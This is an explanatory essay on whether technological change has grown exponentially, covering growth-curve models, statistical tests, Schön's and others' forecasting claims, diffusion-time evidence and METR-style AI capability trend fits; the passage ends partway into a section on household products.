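# Has Technological Change Grown Exponentially for Two Centuries, and What Does the Record Say About AI Forecasts?

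## What exponential technological change means and how it is tested

Technological change is exponential when some measure of technology, such as the speed of vehicles or the number of transistors on a chip, grows by a constant percentage per year. The idea that technology as a whole grows this way is old. In 1910 the architect Daniel Burnham told a town planning conference in London that knowledge was widening geometrically. In the 1960s and 1970s the American philosopher Donald Schön and other writers on technology held that science and technology had been growing exponentially for about two hundred years, as if under a single law. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) now fit similar curves to measurements of what AI systems can do and extend them into the future. The older curves are easier to check because much of the period they projected has passed. The claim itself must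 first be clarified, however, because writers on the subject often combine at least three different claims.

The simplest claim is that a particular measure grows by a constant percentage each year, so that its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line. A stronger claim is that growth is superexponential, meaning that the percentage itself rises and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in a 2001 essay that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially. A third claim is that different technologies share a common law of change. This can mean that they all follow the same kind of curve or, much more boldly, that they all follow it at the same rate.

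Some of these claims can be true when others are false. The engineer Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, examined fourteen technologies and concluded that each one, once under way, improved at a constant percentage rate, while technologies that began later improved faster. On this account, growth is exponential within each technology, and the rate rises only from one technology to the next. The rates differ enormously. Mechanical clocks took about 45 years to become 2.7 times as accurate, while early computers took about one year to become 2.7 times as fast. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) reports rates from 3.1% to 65% a year across technologies, which correspond to doubling times from 23 years to 17 months. If these technologies follow a common law, it is only that each improves exponentially.

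### The growth curves

Most of the argument concerns four curves. In the table, y is the level of the measure and t is time in years. The growth rate is the yearly gain divided by the current level, and the doubling time is how long the measure would take to double at its current growth rate (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). For the last column, every curve starts at 100 and gains 3 in its first year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

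| Curve | Formula | Growth rate | Doubling time | Level after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y = y₀e^(gt) | g, constant | 0.69/g, constant | 36,936 |
| Linear | y = y₀ + bt | b/y, falling | 0.69y/b, lengthening | 700 |
| Logistic | y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | k(1 − y/L), falling towards zero | 0.69/(k(1 − y/L)), lengthening without limit | 988 |
| Hyperbolic | y = C/(T − t) | 1/(T − t), rising | 0.69(T − t), shrinking to zero | infinite after 34 years |

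In the exponential row, a measure that grows 3% a year doubles about every 23 years and rises about 369-fold in 200 years, from 100 to 36,936. It gains 3 in the first year and about 1,108 in the year after the two centuries end, which is also 369 times as much, although the percentage is still 3. The claim that "the rate of change grows exponentially" is therefore right if the rate means the absolute yearly gain, and wrong if it means the percentage. Someone living at the end of the period sees far more change in a year than an ancestor did and may well feel that things are speeding up, even though the doubling time has stayed the same.

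Linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves belong to one family, which Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, write as y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ). The proportional growth rate of the level y is β times y to the power −λ. When λ = 1, this rate falls as the level rises, and growth is linear. As λ approaches 0, the rate approaches the constant β, and growth becomes exponential. When λ is below 0, the rate rises with the level, and growth is hyperbolic. We can therefore test whether a technology grew exponentially by estimating λ and checking whether zero is a plausible value.

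A hyperbola reaches infinity on a definite date. No machine can reach infinite performance, so a hyperbola can at best describe a period that must end before that date. Kurzweil's version of superexponential growth, the double exponential, has no such date. In a double exponential, the logarithm of the measure grows exponentially from some baseline.

### The problem of units

Technology has no natural unit, and the choice of unit can determine the shape of the curve. By Lienhard's figures, early steam engines of Newcomen's type turned 0.63% of the heat in their coal into useful work, and one plant of 1902 turned 26.8%. Efficiency rose more than 40-fold, while the share of heat wasted fell by about a quarter, from 99.4% to 73.2%. Both figures describe the same change, but only the rise in efficiency looks exponential. That rise could not have continued much longer, because efficiency cannot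 exceed 100%.

Lienhard converted each clock's error, in seconds per day, into accuracy by taking its reciprocal, which is the number of days the clock runs before it is one second off. An exponential trend stays exponential under this conversion, so if the error halves every thirty years, accuracy doubles every thirty years. Other trends change shape. If clockmakers cut the error by the same amount every year, the error falls in a straight line, but accuracy follows a hyperbola that approaches infinity as the error nears zero.

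Taking the logarithm of a measure changes the shape of its growth most of all, because exponential growth becomes linear, and sometimes the logarithm is arguably the better measure. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a system completes with 50% probability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult METR's 228 software tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Difficulty therefore increases much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in length. Over most of the range, exponential growth in time horizon would be close to linear growth in the difficulty of tasks that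 systems can complete.

Economists who count ideas also have to choose a unit. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition that it acknowledges is convenient, in which each new idea raises productivity by a constant percentage. Under this definition, a steady flow of ideas produces exponential growth. If each idea instead added a constant amount to productivity, the same flow would produce linear growth.

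A claim about growth can still be meaningful if the person making it names the measure and has a reason to care about it more than its inverse or logarithm. Lienhard chose measures because engineers had been trying to improve them, so the study leaves out the height of buildings and the span of bridges. That seems sensible, though it probably tilts the sample towards technologies that were improving quickly.

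### Testing a growth claim

The usual first step is to plot the logarithm of the measure against time and look for a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Lienhard's plots had correlation coefficients of 0.97 for steam plants and for clocks, and 0.99 for low temperatures. A coefficient of 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on the line.

Those figures are weak evidence for constant percentage growth, because almost any measure that keeps rising will do well on this test. The linear series in the table climbs from 100 to 700 by exactly 3 a year, so its percentage growth drops from 3% to 0.4%, yet the correlation between its logarithm and the date is also 0.97. Linear growth is not a plausible explanation for the clocks, whose accuracy rose tens of thousands of times over, but a gradually changing growth rate is, and the correlation barely reflects such changes. If a measure's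 growth rate rose evenly from 3% to 6% over the record, the correlation would be above 0.99. The useful information is in how the points depart from the line, whether they lie above it in the middle and below it at the ends, or the other way round.

A better test puts rival curves through the same data. Nagy and colleagues did this with six records of data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. They fitted a simple exponential, a hyperbolic curve, a double exponential, and two exponentials joined at a break. A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better, so they charged each curve for its numbers with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

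BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of data points) − 2 ln(likelihood)

The likelihood is the probability of the data under the fitted curve, and a lower BIC is better. They could reject the simple exponential for all six records but could not choose among the other three curves, because those were nearly identical within the period of the data and diverged only beyond it.

Fitting joined exponentials also tests for a break in slope. On a logarithmic plot, the analyst fits one straight line up to some year and a steeper or shallower one after it, choosing the year that gives the best fit. The analyst then checks whether the fit improves by more than two extra parameters would improve it by chance. Picking the year by eye is risky because an analyst with enough freedom over the segments can make the data fit almost any account. A curve with one break is also hard to forecast from, because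 the trend could change again and the formula doesn't give the date.

Assumptions about the scatter around a growth curve can matter as much as the curve itself. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that total factor productivity, which is economic output per combined unit of labour and capital, grows linearly. *report likelihood ratios*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, recalculates the comparison for the United States since 1954. With equally simple models, the data were about 50 times as probable under linear growth as under exponential growth. But year-to-year swings in productivity growth shrank over the period, and a linear model automatically produces shrinking percentage swings. Once both models allowed for this, the ratio fell from 50 to 1.56, enough to raise the probability of linear growth from 50% to 61% for someone who began at even odds.

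Distinguishing linear from exponential growth also takes time. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) calculate in *Is Growth Additive?* that if both start at 2% a year and measurements have a 1% error, the two curves take about ten years to move two standard errors apart. That assumes the analyst already knows the starting trend. With real US data from 1890 onwards, their full test was still inconclusive in 1960, partly because growth had sped up in the 1930s.

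The most demanding test is to fit a curve to the earlier years of data and check its predictions against the later years. Jones and colleagues fitted an exponential and a straight line to American productivity from 1947 to 1983 and used them to predict 1984 to 2019. The straight line came close, but the exponential overshot. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran a similar test on the costs of 53 technologies, repeatedly forecasting from past dates using only the data available by then. They argue that such testing matters most when the model is wrong in some respect, as any model of something as complicated as technology surely is.

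Farmer and Lafond also modeled the errors differently. In the traditional version of Moore's law, each year's cost scatters independently around a fixed line, so a bad year doesn't affect later ones. They instead used a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of each year's cost equals that of the year before plus a constant step and a random shock. Each shock therefore shifts all later costs, and uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast. This version forecast better on average, especially over short periods.

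### Why the start of a logistic curve looks exponential

One rival deserves separate treatment, because early data may be unable to exclude it however good they are. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, found S-shaped curves to be the growth curves that forecasters used most, and the logistic is the standard example. It comes from the equation

dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y

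where L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and what remains, dy/dt = ky, is the equation of exponential growth. At 1% of the ceiling the growth rate is still 99% of its initial value, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 90%. With ordinary noise in the data nobody would notice.

In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) construct S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even unlimited, perfect measurements from the early part of such a curve would contain no information about where the ceiling lies. Early data determine the growth rate well, but the term that causes the slowdown has barely begun to have an effect.

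Neither an exponential record nor a logistic curve that fits it well proves how near a ceiling is. Fitted S-curves tend to underestimate future growth. *Forecasting* (2020) warns that fitting procedures tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints permit, and Sandberg and colleagues found that estimated turning points cluster around the date of the forecast. One of their examples is a July 2020 forecast that Covid-19 infections worldwide would total 14.12 million. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

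The same dispute has arisen over AI. METR fitted an exponential to the time horizons of leading AI systems and reported that it accounted for 98% of the variation in their logarithms. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 of those systems, the last from November 2025, and put the turning point at 6 June 2025. The S-curve had much smaller errors than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured errors in task time, so the few newest systems dominated the comparison. METR had fitted logarithms, where a 10% miss counts the same for an old system as for a new one. Ge and colleagues say the data alone cannot rule out either curve. This kind of fit would also be expected to place the turning point just before the end of the data whether or not growth was slowing. METR kept adding systems until May 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian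 still describe the updated plot as an exponential increase.

Whether a record departs from an exponential may also depend on how broadly one defines the technology. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) notes that researchers have often found S-curves for single components or product generations, while the best performance achieved in a whole field, by anyone using any method, tends to follow an exponential with random fluctuations. Forecasters call a curve that traces the best performance across successive technologies an envelope curve.

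### Stages of change and kinds of measure

Schön divided technological change into invention (creating a new product or process), innovation (bringing it into use) and diffusion (its spread beyond that first use). These stages can be far apart in time. Solar cells were first put to practical use on the satellite Vanguard I in 1958, when a watt of capacity cost hundreds of dollars, and they spread widely on the ground only much later, after the price had fallen by a factor of more than a thousand. Patents, prices and the share of homes with panels would each give a different curve for the same technology. The share of homes cannot exceed 100%, so it must eventually level off, which makes a logistic curve a natural first guess for diffusion but not for a count of inventions.

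Measures of technological change also differ in whether they track effort, such as the number of researchers, output, such as papers, patents or the performance of a machine, or effect, such as productivity in the wider economy. Bloom and colleagues relate effort to growth through an identity in which the growth rate equals the number of researchers times research productivity, the growth obtained per researcher. In computer chips, transistor density grew at a rate near 35% a year for almost half a century, about as close to a steady exponential as any technology has come. Maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth rate of total factor productivity has fallen by a little under half.

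## What Donald Schön claimed and what he doubted

Donald Schön (1930–1997) trained as a philosopher but came to technology through industry and government. According to *Donald Schon (Schön)*, a profile on the education website infed, he spent 1957 to 1963 at the research firm Arthur D. Little, where he formed a new-products group, and then directed the Institute for Applied Technology at the US National Bureau of Standards. In 1966 he headed a federal task force on the government's role in technological forecasting. In three works published between 1967 and 1971, he asserted some parts of the claim that technology grows exponentially under a common law and only reported others.

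In *Technology and Change: The New Heraclitus* (1967), Schön contrasted Parmenides, who held that only permanence is real, with Heraclitus, who held that only change is. He argued that modern society still thought like Parmenides while its technology kept changing. In *Forecasting and Technological Forecasting* (1967), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, he wrote that the time a technology needs to spread widely had fallen radically over two hundred years. The essay also describes an assumption that engineering measures generally grow exponentially, which is the closest it comes to a law common to different technologies, but Schön attributed this assumption to another forecaster and did not adopt it. He later made exponential technical change a premise of his own argument in *Beyond the Stable State* (1971).

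### Envelope curves

The forecasters Schön had in mind were the designer Buckminster Fuller, Ralph Lenz of the US Air Force and Robert Ayres of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. All three used envelope curves, which follow the best performance reached by successive technologies. Lenz (1959) had already tried to make forecasting more explicit in his master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting*.

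Schön's *Daedalus* essay describes how forecasters extrapolate a trend. They pick an engineering parameter, such as the thrust-to-weight ratio of engines, the energy of particle accelerators or the maximum speed of transport. They plot it over a long period (1800 to 1960 for speed), extend the curve to a year such as 2000, and assume that somebody will make whatever inventions the curve requires. For transport, this gives a maximum speed for 2000 without describing the vehicle that would reach it.

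Suppose that every 20 years a new kind of engine arrives whose performance ceiling is three times that of the last. The envelope then rises by about 5.6% a year, although each engine follows its own S-curve and eventually stops improving. If successors arrive every 30 years instead, growth drops to 3.7%. The envelope stays exponential only if inventors keep delivering successors at the same interval and with the same proportional gain, and a plot of past performance doesn't show why they would.

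Lenz and Ayres disagreed about what to do with this gap. Lenz thought forecasters should assume continued "logarithmic" growth, meaning a straight line on a logarithmic scale, unless they had persuasive reasons not to. Ayres treated the envelope as one large S-curve made up of many small ones, and expected the large curve to slow as it neared physical limits. Two forecasters could therefore accept the same data and still make different predictions for the next forty years.

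Schön's main complaint was that the method is hard to refute. If events depart from the curve, its defender can always say that the forecaster chose the wrong parameter. The history of speed shows how much that choice matters. In his bestseller *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler wrote that steam locomotives reached 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, aircraft reached 400 by 1938 and spacecraft circled the earth at 18,000 in the 1960s. The doubling time is 29 years from locomotive to aircraft and between four and six years from aircraft to spacecraft, but a forecaster who counted only vehicles that carry paying passengers would leave the spacecraft out. The objection is much weaker if the forecaster fixes the parameter in advance and sticks to it.

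Schön also cited Frank Lynn's study of how long technologies take to develop and spread. The average was 37 years for those introduced in the early twentieth century and 14 years for those introduced after the Second World War. Both averages come from the twentieth century, so they offer little support for a decline lasting two hundred years. Schön did not extrapolate from them. He wrote that there was "no more reason to suppose" that diffusion periods would shrink indefinitely than that engineering parameters would rise indefinitely. If the average kept falling by the same proportion, it would next be about five years, and then two.

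### Schön's objections to forecasting

Schön also doubted much shorter forecasts. Forecasters lacked uniform and timely data, partly because manufacturers kept information about new production equipment to themselves. In 1965, analysts were forecasting 1975 from data for 1958. Forecasters also had no theory of the conditions under which technology changes. Schön objected to treating technology as though it had a life of its own. New machines spread through an economy in which many variables affect one another at different speeds, with feedback, so a small change in one rate can greatly affect the whole system. Economists, technologists and sociologists each studied a few of these variables, and he knew of no effort to build a more complete theory.

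Without a theory, forecasters projected a few trends and adjusted them by judgment. But a rate that has held on average for decades may not hold for the next five years, and manufacturing productivity might keep its recent pace or shift towards the long-run path of agriculture. Forecasters had to know what kind of curve a trend was following and how far along it was, which they could not determine from the early part of a logistic curve. Even knowing each trend separately would not be enough. Schön compared forecasters of steel and aluminum use in cars to weather forecasters who can track two fronts but cannot foresee what happens when they collide.

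Schön thought that defending extrapolation by pointing to patterns that have held for a very long time assumes what is in dispute, that social systems will resemble their past. Taken strictly, his argument is too broad, since it counts equally against expecting growth to continue and expecting it to stop. It is more useful to ask how often such projections have succeeded, and Schön himself wanted forecasters to spend more effort checking old forecasts. Farmer and Lafond did this kind of checking in their tests on the costs of 53 technologies.

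Forecasting inventions has its own difficulty, because anyone who describes a future invention completely has already invented it. A forecaster can avoid this by predicting only an objective, such as a 50% increase in the thrust-to-weight ratio of aircraft engines, without saying how anyone will achieve it. Envelope curves are forecasts of this kind. But they depend on judgments about technical feasibility, cost, willingness to pay and alternative lines of research, and those judgments require the missing theory.

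Schön was also skeptical about the forecasters themselves. They share their society's assumptions, which the media theorist Marshall McLuhan called its "spell", and those assumptions determine what seems worth predicting. Forecasters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, for example, had a mechanistic bias that became obvious only later. Schön also thought there were too many explanations for technological change, including competition, the supply of labor, rising demand and the wishes of an executive. Each might help in a particular case, but together they gave forecasters more information than they could handle. He doubted that the systems behind technological change were "rational and convergent" enough for any theory to predict them accurately.

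Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Schön pointed to predictions in the 1950s that the United States would soon run short of scientists and engineers. Students responded by changing what they studied in graduate school, and the country ended up with surpluses.

Schön did not reject forecasting. He thought one could probably forecast the spread of synthetic fibers over five years to within 15%, but he had much less confidence in a ten-year forecast for numerically controlled machinery. He noted that forecasts of how fast a technology would spread tended to be too optimistic about the short term and too pessimistic about the long term. He also thought it reasonably safe to say that national output per worker would rise by 2.5% to 3.5% a year over the next decade, which included the start of the 1970s productivity slowdown.

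Schön advised preferring policies that need little foresight. Unemployment insurance works even if the government cannot predict who will claim it, or when or where. A training program, by contrast, can fail because employers no longer want the skills it teaches. Schön counted it against a policy if it required accurate, specific, long-range forecasts. Yet some decisions cannot avoid assumptions about the future, since even declining to forecast assumes that nothing relevant will change. He concluded that governments needed better models as well as a "fleet-footed reaction to the unanticipated".

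### The loss of the stable state

*Beyond the Stable State* turned this advice into a theory of institutions. Neglected Books' *Beyond the Stable State, by Donald Schon* quotes the opening, in which Schön admits he has believed all his life that a calm period will follow a time of troubles. As a child he thought it would come when he grew up. By the stable state he meant the belief that central parts of our lives are constant or that we can make them so. Organizations share this belief and defend it through what he called dynamic conservatism, "a tendency to fight to remain the same".

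In the book, Schön gives exponential growth as the reason this defense now fails. *Donald Schon (Schön)* summarizes his view that technical change was continuing exponentially, and that its pervasiveness and frequency made it "uniquely threatening to the stable state". Schön concluded that nobody could expect a new stable state to last even for a lifetime, and that institutions had to become learning systems, able to transform themselves repeatedly. A business could no longer define itself by one product and its technology. Government had to learn how to solve new public problems and to discard the structures it had built for old ones. The education scholar Stewart Ranson later objected that Schön's idea of governance remained paternalistic, because a society has to decide the purposes of its learning through democratic politics.

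Schön's conclusion depends on how much an institution's surroundings change in the time it takes to adapt, not on whether technology grows exponentially. Technology that improved by 0.1% a year would be growing exponentially, but it would take about 700 years to double and would trouble hardly anyone. Fast linear change could make a skill obsolete every decade for as long as it lasted. *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating* (2019), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, denies that technological change is speeding up. Yet it reports that motor vehicle registrations in the United States rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 22 million in 1926, which is the kind of upheaval Schön had in mind. Stable owners and city governments had to cope with that whether or not technology as a whole was growing exponentially.

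Steady exponential growth is also an awkward explanation for a *loss* of stability. At a constant 3% a year, technology improves about 3.3-fold during a forty-year career, whether the career begins in 1800 or in 1930. If proportional change disturbs institutions, it disturbed them just as much in 1800, and they had no stable state to lose. Schön's argument requires a threshold that society crossed more recently. That threshold could be in the absolute amount of change per year, which keeps rising under exponential growth, or in diffusion time. A technology that takes 37 years to spread can arrive largely as one generation of workers replaces another, but one that takes 14 years will reach people in mid-career. If the threshold is in diffusion time, Lynn's averages support Schön better than an exponential curve does, and would even if diffusion times never fell any further.

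The 1967 essay had already reached much the same conclusion from the premise that forecasts are unreliable, so the case for institutions that learn does not depend on exponential growth. A long slowdown in technical change, such as near the top of a logistic curve, would weaken that case more, because institutions could then become stable again.

### Adams, Toffler, and Starr and Rudman

Some earlier claims of this kind were much bolder. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, the American historian Henry Adams used coal to measure the progress of society. He wrote that the power obtained from the world's coal had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900, which is growth of about 7.2% a year. Those six doublings make a 64-fold rise, but better engines were getting three or four times as much power from a ton of coal by the end of the period, so the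 tonnage would account for only a 16- to 21-fold rise. Adams tested the rate on ocean steamers by halving the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ship every ten years back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower. He did not compare that number with the engine of any actual ship of 1835, which weakens the test.

Adams had no figures for the years before 1820. He proposed a doubling time of fifty or perhaps twenty-five years for the eighteenth century, and remarked that the period mattered little until people admitted the acceleration. But his claim that the doubling time shortened rests entirely on the difference between the ten years he had estimated and the longer period he had guessed. The coal record by itself shows exponential growth. Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher of science, later took up Adams's law in writing about the growth of science.

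By 1909 Adams had a formula that divided the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the one before. He presented it in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. A religious phase of 90,000 years led to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about 17.5 years would follow, then an "ethereal" phase of about four, and thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

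The formula is flawed because its answer depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but the same period is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. Adams presented the scheme as a guess for physicists to correct, and he allowed that thought might simply enter a long stationary period. In the earlier chapter he had also written that a mind that grew like a vegetable must reach its limits of growth. Still, he was far less cautious than Schön, insisting there that a law of acceleration would not relax to suit human convenience.

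Toffler was closer to Schön in time and in his conclusion, since he too believed that the normal institutions of industrial society could no longer contain the change. He used nearly the same three stages and joined them into a loop in which the spread of one technology helps people think of the next. But he made a stronger claim about growth, writing that the rich countries were doubling their output about every fifteen years and that "the doubling times are shrinking". His growth rates for these countries covered only 1960 to 1968, yet he projected five doublings over a seventy-year lifetime. He reported the same fifteen-year doubling for scientific journals and articles, which is in line with the counts of the historian of science Derek de Solla Price.

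Toffler argued that technological change accelerates through combination, because the number of possible combinations rises exponentially as the number of machines and techniques rises arithmetically. That is correct if a combination can include any number of machines. Twenty machines allow about a million combinations, and forty allow about a trillion. If useful inventions mostly join two existing ones, the numbers are 190 and 780, and growth is much slower than exponential. The argument also leaves out the effort of finding the few combinations worth building.

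Toffler also quoted the economist Kenneth Boulding, who said that almost as much had happened since his birth as in all the time before it. On any long-running exponential curve, the latest doubling period adds about as much as all earlier growth combined, so anyone whose age equals the doubling time could say the same thing at any date. The remark therefore does not show that Boulding's era was unique or that the growth rate had changed.

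Chauncey Starr and Richard Rudman, writing in *Science* in 1973, tied exponential growth in technology to society's resources and expectations. In the simplest model of such feedback, technology grows each year by a fixed fraction, k, of its current level, which gives exponential growth. That fraction stays fixed only while a richer society keeps investing a similar share of its resources in new technology, gets a similar proportional return, and expects enough from the results to keep investing. Growth would slow if resources became scarce or people lost interest in further improvement, and would stop if k fell to zero.

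## How long new technologies take to spread

Schön's claim that new technologies were spreading faster rested on figures that Frank Lynn compiled for the US National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Congress had created the commission in 1964, when many people blamed new machines for persistent unemployment. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), describes Lynn's study of 20 major innovations whose commercial development began between 1885 and 1950. Lynn divided the history of each into two stages. Incubation began with a basic discovery and proof that it was technically feasible, and ended when someone saw commercial potential and committed money. Commercial development then lasted until the innovation reached the market as a product or went into use as a process. The table gives the average length of each stage in years.

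| Period | Incubation | Commercial development | Discovery to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–1944 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–1964 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The last column ends at the launch, so none of these figures measures how long a technology took to spread. Schön mistakenly treated the 37 and 14 years as times to "widespread diffusion". The figures therefore don't support his view that institutions could no longer keep up, because institutions don't have to adapt to a product that is not yet on sale.

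Incubation, the time a discovery lay unused before anyone recognized the opportunity, accounts for 21 of the 23 years by which the total fell. It may have shortened because firms and governments were paying far more people to look for opportunities. Companies in 1900 already needed only about seven years to turn a recognized opportunity into a product.

The commission gave no comparable averages for diffusion itself. It reported that diffusion sped up considerably between the early part of the century and the interwar years, but only slightly after 1945. The economist Edwin Mansfield, whose work the commission also used, studied 12 innovations in four industries, including the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine. He found only a slight and unclear tendency for later innovations to spread faster. It took between 1 and 15 years from an innovation's first use for half the firms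 in its industry to adopt it.

The two stages may still be connected. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999) found that household durables with a longer wait between development and launch also took longer to reach their peak sales. If the same relationship held across successive generations of products, shorter incubation would mean faster diffusion, but a pattern among different kinds of products is only weak evidence that it does.

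### Testing Lynn's figures

A study that ends in the mid-1960s can easily make postwar technologies look fast, because any that came into use after 1945 and were widespread by 1965 must have spread in under 20 years. Slower ones would be left out. The effect can be large. Suppose that technologies came into use at a steady rate between 1945 and 1965 and took from 0 to 40 years to spread, with every duration equally likely. The true average would be 20 years, but only a quarter of the technologies would have spread by 1965, and those would have taken less than seven years on average.

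This could account for the slight acceleration in diffusion after 1945. It affects the 14-year average much less, because that average is measured backwards from each product's launch. A product launched in 1955 could enter the sample even if the discovery behind it dated from 1900. Some bias may remain, since people in the 1960s would have more easily recognized a recent innovation as major if it had succeeded quickly.

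The small sample is a bigger problem. Twenty innovations over three periods is an average of fewer than seven per period, so one discovery that waited 60 years instead of 10 would add about seven years to its period's average. *A Survey of SPS 1976 PRC* (1976), which covers plans for solar power stations in space, reviewed the same 20 cases and found so much variation, especially in incubation, that it gave the averages little importance.

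The average also depends on the mix of innovations. Consumer innovations took an average of 20 years from discovery to launch and industrial ones 34, while innovations developed with federal money took 19 years and privately funded ones 31. A postwar sample with more consumer goods or federal projects would have a lower average even if nothing else had changed. But the mix probably does not explain the whole drop, because the postwar average of 14 years is lower than the average for any of those groups.

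Larger collections of cases offer little support for Lynn's claim. Arnulf Grübler's *Time for a Change* cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations from the past two centuries, which typically took 15 to 40 years to get from invention to first use. *Technological Rates of Change*, a set of slides by the Yale industrial ecologist Graedel, reports that this lag varies randomly and has not shortened. As an example of a long lag, Graedel gives the "secret communication system" that the actress Hedy Lamarr and the composer George Antheil patented in 1942. The US Navy thought it useless, and mobile phones began using the same principle about 50 years later.

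Even if Lynn's three averages were exact, they would be a poor basis for extrapolation, because a straight line fits them better than an exponential curve but leads to an impossible forecast. Plotted at the middle of each period, the averages lie almost perfectly on a line that runs from 37 years in 1902 through 24 in 1932 to 14 in late 1954. If extended, the line reaches zero in about 1986, after which the time from discovery to product launch would be negative. An exponential curve through the first and last points halves every 37 years and gives a possible figure for 2025, just under four years, but it predicts 21 years for the middle period, where Lynn found 24.

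### Diffusion times over two centuries

Grübler, a researcher at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, measured diffusion directly. His diffusion time is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final extent, usually on a fitted logistic curve. In the logistic formula, the term e^(−k(t − t₀)) equals 9 when the technology is at 10% of its ceiling and 1/9 when it is at 90%. The time between them is therefore

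diffusion time = 2 ln(9)/k = ln(81)/k ≈ 4.4/k

where k is the growth rate at the very start of the curve. A technology with a diffusion time of 31 years begins by growing about 14% a year, and one with a diffusion time of 12 years begins by growing about 37% a year. Anyone who says that diffusion times are shrinking is therefore also saying that newer technologies start with higher rates of exponential growth.

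| Technology | Years from 10% to 90% | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US canals | 31 | Grübler |
| US railways | 55 | Grübler |
| US surfaced roads | 64 | Grübler |
| Cars in place of horses, US | 12 | Grübler |
| Catalytic converters in US cars | 12 | Grübler |
| Radio in US homes | 25 | Graedel |
| Color television in place of black and white, US | 15 | Graedel |

Each new transport network took longer to spread than the last, but the later networks were also much larger. Railways eventually reached about ten times the length of the canals, and surfaced roads about a hundred times, so builders were adding far more miles per year. Cars replaced horses as fast as cars with catalytic converters later replaced cars without them, although the first change was largely over by the 1930s and the second began in the 1970s. Grübler suggests this is probably because horses and cars both have working lives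 of about ten to twelve years, and owners mostly switched when they had to replace the old one.

These figures are less precise than they look. Graedel gives the canals a diffusion time of 24 years rather than 31, with nearly the same ceiling of about 4,000 miles. This seven-year difference between two fits to the same network is as large as some of the changes that people cite as evidence of acceleration.

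Grübler also found old examples of rapid diffusion. Cistercian monasteries spread through medieval Europe about as fast as canals spread through the United States. In 1830, English farm workers began destroying threshing machines, and the attacks went from 10% to 90% of their final number in 13 days. News could evidently travel fast enough to change behavior long before the telephone. Postage stamps needed no large network of their own, but the last of 37 independent states adopted them almost fifty years after Britain introduced them in 1840.

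Grübler then assembled two larger samples for the United States, of 117 and 265 cases. They cover energy, transport, manufacturing, farming, household goods and weapons, along with social changes such as the spread of literacy. Diffusion times ranged from a few years to two or three centuries. The most common times were between 15 and 30 years, but a few very slow processes raised the averages to between 40 and 60.

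The standard deviations were about as large as the averages. With a standard deviation of about 45 years, two random groups of ten technologies could easily have average diffusion times 20 years apart, even if the underlying pace of diffusion had not changed. A handful of famous products is therefore too few to establish a trend.

Grübler concluded that individual technologies spread no faster than they used to, other things being equal, but that many more of them were spreading at once. That would produce more change per year even if diffusion times stayed the same, and may explain much of what people experience as acceleration. He also averaged the growth rates of all the processes under way in each year since 1800. This average rose over the long run, with peaks around 1840, 1912 and 1970, and fell after 1970. Having more technologies would not by itself raise an average, so either the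 mix must have shifted towards goods that people replace quickly, or the sample overrepresents such goods in later years, a possibility Grübler acknowledged.

The case for a common law of diffusion is stronger for its shape than for its speed. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, includes work with several colleagues on 120 histories of technology adoption. One type of S-curve explained nearly 95% of the variance across technologies and predicted data outside the fitted period better than the alternatives. This curve is asymmetric, whereas a logistic curve takes as long to climb from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%. Wagenvoort found that real technologies systematically depart from the logistic pattern.

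Although the curves share a shape, each technology has its own speed and ceiling, so forecasts remain very uncertain. Wagenvoort's forecast for solar power in 2050, which uses the shared curve, has a 90% range from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a 36-fold difference. The sample also includes only histories that cover a complete S-curve, so it omits technologies that are still spreading slowly, much as a study of postwar innovations would if it ended in 1965.

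### Household products

Household goods allow a fairer comparison over time because they can all be measured by the share of homes that own one, but the evidence still conflicts. Estimates published in 1992 for a large set of home appliances showed no statistical relationship between the year a product was introduced and how fast it spread.

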